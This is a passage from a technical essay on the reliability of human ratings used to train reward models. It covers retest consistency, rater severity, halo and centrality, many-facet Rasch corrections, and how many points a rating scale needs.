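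The rater may still have had a reason for each score. The reply is a good greeting (100), nothing special (50), and almost empty of content (10). The scale ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" with no guidance on which standard to apply. PRISM also showed up to four models' opening replies together, so a livelier greeting next to this one could have lowered its score. None of the three scores is much evidence of the reply's quality, but that may be due more to the instructions than to the rater.

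### How to test a rater

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. Temporal consistency compares a rater's scores for the same item at different times. Framing consistency compares scores for items that mean the same but use different words, and order consistency compares scores when the order of presentation changes. Cross-item consistency checks whether a rater takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value. For a numeric scale, the temporal test comes down to

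$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|r_a(x,t_1)-r_a(x,t_2)| \le \tau\,\bigr]$$

A rater's stability can be measured as the share of repeated items on which the rater's two scores differ by no more than a set tolerance. The suggested tolerance is 15 points on a 100-point scale and one point on a five-point scale. The second is looser than it looks, because one point is a quarter of the five-point scale's range.

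By their estimate, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job at 50 cents an item adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to catch someone who is clicking at random, but it is too imprecise to rank raters. A rater who passes 15 of 20 repeats has an estimated consistency rate of 75%, give or take nearly 20 points.

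### Repeated scores in PRISM

PRISM's raters moved a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. They had no guidelines on what makes a response good, so they nearly fit the definition of untrained raters. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise within each person's scores.

PRISM was not designed as a retest study, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for accidental repeats. They looked for pairs of near-identical prompts from the same rater and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. They report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs.

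Neither figure measures instability alone. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater may have thought one response was better than the other. The 56% better matches a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, with 43,933 pairs and a 55% inconsistency rate. Pairing four opening responses in each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations would give 48,066 pairs, so that pool is probably mostly different responses to the same prompt. If so, the 55% partly measures how well raters told responses apart, which a reward model needs them to do.

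Requiring the same model as well left 44 pairs, with an average gap of 35 points between scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. A typical constructed preference was a pair of scores, 87 and 54, for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In one measurement artefact, the same rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question.

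They acknowledge that these 44 pairs cannot show how often raters contradict themselves, because they selected the pairs for having different scores. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, were labelled non-attitudes, which they count as evidence for their scheme. But one criterion for that label was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so the result follows partly from the criteria.

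Some of the 44 may be duplicates shown side by side rather than repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and two samples from one model sometimes match word for word. A long reply to a thank-you message about investment advice, scored 100 and 50, looks like such a duplicate. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, and a rater might well leave the slider there for a response they had just scored.

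### Wording in PluriHarms

The second dataset is better suited to the framing test. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 crowdworkers each score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children. The workers saw no responses to the prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that in three pairs the two prompts meant the same thing. For those three, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, and 8% of the paired scores were in the wrong order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

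Raters' consistency varied a lot between pairs of equivalent prompts. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. That share was 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app and 24% for two requests for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these gaps to wording. The reactor data supports this explanation well, since the average score was 79.6 for one version and 64.7 for the other. For the app questions the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the large gaps must have gone in both directions and nearly cancelled out. That looks more like random error, or like raters disagreeing about which wording is worse. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the effect of wording can't be separated from raters' inconsistency. There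 were also only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. Both numbers rest on another measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and computed, for each rater and theme,

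$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1.

This measure can penalise careful raters. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that vary widely in severity. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions children gets a ratio near zero on that theme, while one who gives 10 to the mild prompts and 90 to the alarming ones gets a high ratio and counts as inconsistent. The second rater also has a lower average harm score, which may partly explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues read that correlation as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

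The average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters differ by 13 points. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To count flipped labels, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, so the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters is closer to 11%. They don't report how many verdicts would flip if they split the raters at random. Li and colleagues had aimed for nearly two thirds of the prompts to come from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift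 in scores can easily change the majority verdict.

The scores contain more than noise. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's own scores on 100 prompts, it predicted that person's scores on the other 50 with an average error of 20 points. When they gave it the group's average scores instead, the error was 25 points. Some of that improvement may come only from learning how harshly each person scores, but purely random scores would have produced no improvement.

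### From harm to helpfulness

Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, which they say is true of many RLHF tasks. They are concerned about contested judgements, such as those about political neutrality or harm. PluriHarms is an extreme case even among these, since its prompts are borderline by design and many of its raters presumably know little about reactors.

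In PRISM, 26 of the 44 inconsistent pairs involved generic or factual content, and only four involved contested values. One rater gave the same accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a hidden container in an outdoor treasure hunt) scores of 89 and 15. These counts don't show whether scores for ordinary content are more or less stable, because we don't know how many such items people scored consistently. Ordinary helpfulness scores need their own retest studies, and few exist.

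The closest evidence is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". These were pairwise choices about personalisation, so the results apply only loosely to scores, but they suggest that untrained people are often inconsistent when the difference seems small to them.

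Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. When they scored the same pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, every repeated score was within one point of the first. This pattern is expected when $p$ is large, but two random scores on a five-point scale would also fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.

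How stable a rater's judgments are seems to depend on how much interpretation the task requires. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a scholar labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and, weeks or months later, made the same decisions more than 99% of the time, mostly on formulaic phrases. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but named the functions differently. Scoring helpfulness is probably more like naming those functions.

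Raters' standards can also drift during a long project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) had three native speakers label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Drift would explain the difference, but so would the labellers working side by side and comparing notes. Some change may also be improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after practice, and low agreement between the two sets could mean that people learned something.

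### Unsteady judgements can still show a weak preference

Economists and psychologists usually explain inconsistent choices with the random-utility model, in which a person's liking for an option varies from moment to moment around a stable average. Under this model, someone who prefers response A to response B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A. The Bradley-Terry model already treats choices this way, so a 75% chance of choosing A corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

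A rater who chooses the response they prefer 75% of the time would look unreliable on a retest. Their chance of making the same choice twice is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, not far above the 0.5 expected from random choice. By the same formula, the 68% from the memory study implies an 80% chance of choosing the preferred response each time, if all the comparisons were equally hard and none of the mismatches were ties. A developer who collected enough of these choices could recover the preference.

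Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for constructed preferences but think it fails in two cases. One is the non-attitude, where the rater has no preference to recover. For pairwise choices, this seems the less serious case. If people choose at random between two greetings, the choices average out to 50% and the model learns that neither is better, so the data wastes money but doesn't mislead the model. Random scores are worse for regression, because the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 would go into training as a mediocre 53.

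In the other case, responses vary with something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that a richer model, with separate parameters for each rater or item, could account for some of this variation. They still want to separate the four kinds of response because each needs a different remedy. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

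Averages over many judgements can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, randomly split its human judgements into halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly (reliability of about 0.97). A bias that most raters share would make the halves match just as well as a real preference would. In PluriHarms, the two reactor prompts were still 15 points apart after averaging over 91 raters.

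## Systematic differences between raters and how to correct them

Some disagreement between raters is systematic. In the earlier example, rater B was always one point harsher than rater A. A developer who knows about such a pattern can correct for it, so low agreement caused by systematic differences supports the second premise much less than low agreement caused by random error.

### Severity, centrality, extremity and halo

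Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other raters do, and leniency is its opposite. Centrality is a tendency to use only the middle of the scale, and extremity is a tendency to favour its ends. Jin and Eckes (2022) treat centrality and extremity as opposite ends of one continuum. The table shows how raters with each habit might score five responses that most raters would score from 0 to 4:

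| Response | Most raters | Severe rater | Central rater | Extreme rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The severe rater scores each response one point lower than the others do, except response 1, where the scale doesn't go any lower. The central rater gives a 2 to three responses of different quality. The extreme rater gives the two worst responses the same score, does the same with the two best, and exaggerates the gap between the bad and good responses.

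Halo occurs when one impression of a response affects its scores on every attribute. Suppose a polished answer full of errors deserves a 4 for coherence and a 1 for correctness, and a clumsy but accurate answer deserves a 2 and a 4. A rater influenced by the polish might give the first answer a 4 and a 3, and the second a 2 and a 2. The answer with the higher coherence score now also has the higher correctness score, even though it is less accurate.

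Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, expect rater effects to do more damage in AI work than in educational testing. Testing companies employ large pools of experienced raters, so a few unusual raters have little effect on the results. AI developers often hire smaller, less practised groups through crowdsourcing sites or data vendors. Even so, Eckes, in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, found that raters for a German language test differed strongly in severity, although they were fairly consistent in their overall ratings.

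### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so either score accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other. The correlation in the original HelpSteer was 0.853. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to better responses, because nearly all the new ones were coherent and their helpfulness therefore depended more on factual accuracy.

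The instructions would produce a high correlation between helpfulness and correctness even without halo. They define correctness to include completeness, and a response earns a 4 for correctness only if it fully does what the prompt asks. They also describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". The published examples include four responses scored on both attributes, and the two scores never differ by more than a point. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of language models that score student essays, points out that correlated sub-scores alone are not evidence of halo, because people who are good at one part of a task tend to be good at the others.

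The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness is high enough to suggest that, beyond any real link between the two, raters who score a response too high on one also tend to score it too high on the other. After filtering, the raters' agreement on each attribute was about 0.79 by quadratic weighted kappa, which serves here as a rough single-rater reliability. Averaging three raters would raise it to about 0.92. If each rater's errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the averaged scores could not correlate at more than about 0.92 (or 0.79 for single scores), even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing.

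A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would severity, since a harsh rater is probably harsh on both attributes. Missed errors would produce it too, because a rater who misses a factual error will overrate the response's correctness and, reasonably, its helpfulness. The much lower correlation between coherence and helpfulness (0.498) is only weak evidence against a halo effect across all attributes, because coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for a halo to affect.

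Anyone with the individual scores could also correlate one rater's helpfulness score with a different rater's correctness score for the same response. One rater's halo effect cannot raise that correlation. Whether halo links the two scores matters most to a developer who adds them together. To get a single reward from their 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65 and correctness a weight of 0.8, so any impression that shapes both scores dominates the total.

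### When severity cancels

In the earlier model of a score, a rater's severity $c_j$ cancels when the same rater scores both responses:

$$s_{1j} - s_{2j} = (t_1 - t_2) + (e_{1j} - e_{2j})$$

With a different rater $k$ for the second response, it does not:

$$s_{1j} - s_{2k} = (t_1 - t_2) + (c_j - c_k) + (e_{1j} - e_{2k})$$

Suppose the first response is really half a point better, and that rater severity and the remaining error each have a standard deviation of half a point. If both are normally distributed and scores aren't rounded, one rater scoring both responses orders them correctly 76% of the time. Two raters scoring one response each do so 69% of the time. The extra mistakes would enter the training data as reversed pairs.

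HelpSteer2's raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. A rater's severity should therefore mostly cancel out in preference pairs built from the scores, but not in the targets for a regression model.

The cancellation also fails at the ends of the scale. The severe rater in the table gives both response 1 and response 2 a 0, so a developer who drops ties would lose the pair. Centrality does not cancel at all. Most raters score response 4 two points above response 2, but the central rater gives them the same score. Centrality seldom reverses the order of two responses, but it produces ties and shrinks the differences that a margin loss relies on.

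### Subtracting the mean and standardising

The simplest correction for severity is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores:

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j$$

Subtracting each rater's mean score corrects for differences in strictness if every rater sees responses that are about equally good on average. Suppose two equally strict raters score different systems. One gives a strong system's responses 2, 3 and 4, and the other gives a weak system's responses 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting each rater's mean turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1, which removes a real difference of two points between the systems.

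Assigning responses at random prevents this in the long run, but a rater's average is noisy when it is based on few responses. Helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27, so the average of 20 randomly assigned responses has a standard error of about 0.28 points, and the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.13. For a rater with only a handful of responses, the correction could easily add more error than it removes.

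Standardising also divides by the rater's own standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j}{\text{SD}_j}$$

Standardising puts central and extreme raters on a common spread. In the table, most raters' scores of 0 and 4 become −1.41 and 1.41, and the central rater's scores of 1 and 3 become −1.58 and 1.58. But the central rater's three 2s all become 0, because rescaling can't recover distinctions the rater never recorded. Standardising also assumes that every rater saw equally varied responses. A rater who saw five similar responses would look central, and dividing by that rater's standard deviation would inflate trivial differences between them.

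Sunkavalli's audit tested such corrections on 12 language models rather than human raters. The models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and their root-mean-square error against human scores averaged 191 points. Removing each model's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, lowered the error on other essays to 160 points. Matching the spread as well lowered it to 154. A more flexible method, which converts each score to the human score at the same percentile, overfitted the 100 essays and lowered the error only to 178. Most of the error remained because the models and the human graders disagreed about which essays were better.

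A rater's severity can also vary with the quality of the response. On two of four sets of English essays, all 11 models that Sunkavalli tested became harsher, relative to a trained human rater, as the essays got better. The pattern was absent on a third set and reversed on the fourth. Where severity varies with quality, subtracting one number per rater will overcorrect some responses and undercorrect others.

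### The many-facet Rasch model

A stronger correction, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates the quality of the responses and the habits of the raters at the same time. The original Rasch model of test answers has two facets, the test takers and the questions. The many-facet version adds others, such as raters, scoring criteria and tasks (Eckes, 2009, *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*).

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version (with the letters changed to match the earlier equations):

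$$\log\frac{P_{idjk}}{P_{idj(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_d - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives response $i$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on dimension $d$, such as accuracy or coherence. A value of 0 means that the two scores are equally likely, and a value of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher one. On the right side:

- $\theta_i$ is the quality of the response.
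- $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of the dimension, which is larger if high scores are harder to earn on it.
- $\rho_j$ is the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_{jk}$ is the threshold that a response has to pass to move from $k-1$ to $k$ with this rater.

The formula has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that the response competes against a standard instead of another response.

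Take a response with quality 1, a dimension with difficulty 0, and a scale of 0 to 4 with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater of average severity ($\rho = 0$), the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are $1 - 0 - 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$, or odds of 1.65 to 1. For a severe rater ($\rho = 1$) they are −0.5, or odds of 0.61 to 1. Working out all four steps in this way, and scaling the results so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives:

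| Rater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 2.87 |
| Severe | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 2.00 |

The model therefore predicts a 2 from the severe rater and a 3 from the average one for the same response. In practice a developer has only the scores, so they use software to find the values of $\theta$, $\delta$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ that together best fit all the scores. The developer can then use the estimates of $\theta$ in place of raw averages.

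Each rater has a separate set of thresholds, so the thresholds describe centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves about which spacing indicates it. Their prose associates centrality with closely spaced thresholds, but their index of centrality is the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, and they treat a large value, which means widely spaced thresholds, as a sign of centrality.

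The equation settles the matter in favour of the index. Take a good response, with quality 2, and two raters of average severity. If the first rater's thresholds are far apart, at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are $2 - 3 = -1$, and the response gets a 4 only 21% of the time. If the second rater's thresholds are close together, at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the same log-odds are 1.7, and the response gets a 4 about 82% of the time. Wide spacing makes the end scores hard to reach, so it indicates centrality, and close spacing indicates extremity. (Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order, which points to a problem with the scale itself.)

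*A new item response theory model for rater centrality (2022)* reports that leaving rater centrality out of the model gave poor estimates of people's ability and made the scores look less reliable than they were. Halo is harder to handle. According to Eckes and Jin (2022), no facets model was designed to detect and measure it until Jin and Chiu introduced one in 2022. The equation above has no term for halo, so fitting it will not remove halo from the scores.

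### Why raters must overlap

Suppose rater A gives two responses a 4 and a 3, and rater B gives two other responses a 2 and a 1. B may be two points harsher, or B's responses may be two points worse, and nothing in the four scores can decide between these explanations. The equation has the same problem. Adding 1 to the quality of everything B scored, and 1 to B's severity, leaves $\theta_i - \rho_j$ as it was, so the scores are exactly as probable as before. (This is how $f(x)$ cancelled in the Bradley-Terry loss.)

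If raters A and B score different responses and B's scores average two points lower, B may be harsher or B's responses may be worse. Having both raters score the same response helps separate these explanations. If A gives it a 3 and B gives it a 1, B looks two points harsher, and the other responses were probably about equally good. One shared response is weak evidence, because each score contains random error. If that error has a standard deviation of half a point, the estimated gap in severity has a standard error of 0.71 points with one shared response and 0.16 with twenty. Raters A and C can be compared even if they share no responses, as long as each shares some with B.

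Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, but warn that this is not enough if one group of raters scores responses that nobody outside the group sees. The original HelpSteer had a single rater per response, so separating rater severity from response quality would have required an assumption such as random assignment. HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per response. Few of its 1,000 or so raters scored many of the same responses, but chains of shared responses probably connect most of them.

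### Correcting OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The dataset has 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources. Most of the sources were language models, some of them trained with human feedback, but they also included human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

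Among the 371 summaries scored by at least two raters, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. On accuracy, the raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the low kappas an artefact of skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s. They concede that the skew might reflect either good summaries or raters' inability to tell the levels of the scale apart. In the second case, the low kappas would correctly indicate poor reliability.

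Most raters had a severity near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also showed strong centrality. Only the three severe raters had scores that did not cluster at the top of the scale. The model measures severity relative to the other raters, so it can't show whether these three were too harsh or the other twelve too generous.

The correction changed the ranking of the systems. The model with the highest average raw score was based on T5, a language model from Google. Next came a model trained on human-written news summaries, and then a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained with human feedback. After the correction, the third model and a smaller one trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking misrepresented the systems,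 and that severe and central raters, including rater 10, had lowered the rank of the human-feedback models.

Differences in rater harshness may not explain the change in ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. A statistical model with no rater terms had also already moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second, so part of the change had another cause.

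The fitting method may explain some of the rest. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model covering all the systems, so they fitted one for each system. Separate fits do not automatically share a zero point, which makes their quality estimates hard to compare. Separate fits also give each rater a different severity estimate for each system. If a rater scores one system low because of a fault that others missed, the model can attribute the low scores to severity and adjust the system's quality estimate upward.

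The raters also overlapped little. Many summaries had only one rater, and the 371 with two or more average about 20 per system. The new ranking has no outside check either. The researchers could have had new raters compare the systems side by side, or tested whether corrected scores predict a held-out rater's judgements better than raw scores do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept, and the results support no more than that. The case for looking more closely at rater 10 doesn't depend on the ranking.

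### Raters who are consistent but not identical

If a developer can estimate how severe each rater is, raters don't need to give the same scores, as long as each applies their own standards consistently. Under the Rasch model, a harsh rater and a lenient one should give the same response different scores, so agreement between them would be a sign of a problem.

The Measuring Hate Speech project applied this view to crowdworkers. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, had about 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers label 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The workers answered ten items about each comment, including whether it was respectful, whether it insulted or dehumanised a group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. Kennedy and colleagues then combined the answers into one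 continuous score with a many-facet Rasch model. Most earlier projects had instead asked whether a comment was hate speech and tried to maximise agreement on the answer.

The researchers planned how workers' comments would overlap. Each worker got 26 comments, 20 of them new and six from a small reference set that ranged from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Four workers were due to see each new comment, in randomly assigned batches, and hundreds scored each reference comment. This connected all the workers and comments in a single network, with any two at most six links apart. Every worker also saw comments from across the range, so nobody could look severe merely because their batch was mild.

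The comment scores had an estimated reliability of 0.94, even though the workers were nearly untrained. This is far higher than the agreement figures for crowdworkers in earlier sections, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Each score pooled up to 40 answers (ten items from four workers), and the researchers deliberately chose comments that varied widely. One worker's ten answers about a comment are also not independent, and halo would make them less so. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model allowing for this dependence would give a more accurate figure. They also removed low-quality workers in several rounds and merged answer options that workers had trouble telling apart.

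The correction does less than the 0.94 may suggest. It assigns each rater the same severity value on every response. A single value cannot represent someone who is harsh only on sexist comments, or who values brevity more than most people do, although researchers can extend the model to test for specific patterns like these. In the terms of the previous section, the correction removes $c_j$ but leaves the rater's lasting opinions about particular responses ($p_{ij}$) and the changes from one occasion to the next ($e_{ijk}$). Raters who contradict themselves also fail the Rasch standard. The model can help identify them but cannot correct their scores.

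In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to scores from three experts and five crowdworkers, who had judged 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Even with rater severity included in the model, scores typically differed from the model's predictions by 0.89 points (root mean square). Some of that gap is not rater error, because the model gave each summary a single overall quality level, and a summary can be fluent but inaccurate. Still, the gap is large for a five-point scale, which suggests that severity accounted for only part of these raters' disagreement.

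### Language models as raters

Language models that score responses show some of the same effects. In Sunkavalli's audit, the most lenient of the 12 models scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human graders on average and the harshest scored them 189 points below, a range of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a model by correlation would not notice this difference. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Replacing one version of Claude Sonnet with the next lowered scores by 133 points, so a dataset that mixed the two would have inconsistent scores. The audit leaves open whether models show more halo than trained people. A first comparison suggested that they had at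 least as much, but it used different essays and scoring criteria for the two groups. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and criteria, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the six cheaper models tested, from a median residual correlation of 0.31 to 0.16.

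## How many points a scale needs and how to label them

Part of the error in a coarse score comes from the scale itself. A rater who thinks a response is worth 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 4 has to round it to 3. This rounding causes only a small part of the disagreement among untrained raters, so adding points to the scale would remove little of it.

### What rounding costs

Suppose raters round to the nearest whole point, and a response's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range that rounds to a given score. The rounding error $e$ then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value equally likely, and its variance is

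$$\int_{-0.5}^{0.5} e^2\,de = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, so their variance is about 1.61. Rounding would account for about 0.083 of that, or 5%. Rater error accounts for more. If the filtered agreement of 0.79 is a fair guide to reliability, error makes up about 0.34 of the variance, and rounding is a quarter of that error. If untrained raters produced scores with the same variance but a reliability of 0.2, error would make up about 1.29, and an infinitely fine scale would remove only about 0.083 of it.

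Some disagreement between raters helps to undo the rounding. If three raters all judge a response to be worth 2.4, they all give it a 2, and averaging cannot recover the missing 0.4. But if raters' judgements scatter around 2.4 with a standard deviation of half a point, many give it a 3 and a few give it a 1 or a 4. The average over many such raters is almost exactly 2.4.

The figure of 1/12 also assumes that the scale covers the full range of response quality, and ceiling effects violate that assumption. If the true quality of every response to a prompt is between 3.6 and 4.4, they all get a 4 and rounding erases the differences between them. HelpSteer2's coherence scores, which cluster near the top, are close to this case. A stricter definition of the top label would help there, but adding points at the bottom of the scale would not.

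Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated scales of 2 to 100 points. In their set-up, true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The rater's impression adds a random error, and the boundaries between points divide the range from −2 to 2 evenly. On these assumptions, the correlation between one rater's score and the true quality is:

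| Points | No rater error | Error as large as the real differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| No rounding | 1 | 0.71 |

With five points and a perfect rater, the loss is about 8% of the variance instead of 5%, because a few responses lie beyond the ends of the scale. Going from two points to five helps both raters noticeably, but going from five to ten hardly helps either, and the second rater remains far behind the first however many points the scale has. Sun and colleagues measured rank correlations instead and found the same pattern, with steep gains up to about four to six points and a plateau somewhere between five and ten.

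### Ties

Rounding also produces ties, which matter more to a developer who turns scores into pairs. If one response is really 0.3 points better than another, a rounding boundary falls between them only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, both get the same score, and a developer who discards ties loses the pair.

Coarse scores harm regression less than pairwise training. When a boundary falls in the gap, the two scores differ by a full point, so the average difference over many pairs with the same gap is still 0.3. A regression model with enough data can learn from that average. The pairwise method loses most of its data on small differences, even though raters often prefer one of two responses they scored equally.

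Scales with fewer points produce more ties. If raters used every point equally often, two unrelated responses would tie 14% of the time on a seven-point scale, 20% on five points, 33% on three and 50% on two. Responses to the same prompt are usually more alike, so they should tie more often.

A finer scale breaks these ties, but a noisy rater will break many of them the wrong way. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of half a point, a rater correctly ranks two responses that differ by 0.3 points about 66% of the time, even without rounding. The extra pairs contain some signal, but about a third of them are reversed.

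### People describing their own views

Most research on the number of points comes from questionnaires about people's own attitudes and experiences. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, 134 of them undergraduates, to choose a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person scored five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on 11 different scales in random order. Ten of the scales had 2 to 11 points and the last had 101. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of the respondents filled in the same questionnaire again. Some of the results were:

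| Points | Retest reliability | Correlation with an overall score | "Allowed you to express your feelings" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79 |

In Preston and Colman's tests, scales of two, three and four points did worse than longer ones on several measures, but the five-point scale did not differ significantly from any longer scale on any measure of reliability or validity. Respondents also found the five-point scale the easiest to use. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points and think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified, but their results give little support for that criticism.

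The study provides little evidence of how well respondents agree with each other. Each scored a place of their own choosing, so it has no scores from different people for the same place. Retest reliability also counts a person's lasting private opinions as signal. The coefficients are high partly because the places varied widely. A third of the respondents gave their place an overall score of 25 or less out of 100, and another third gave theirs more than 80.

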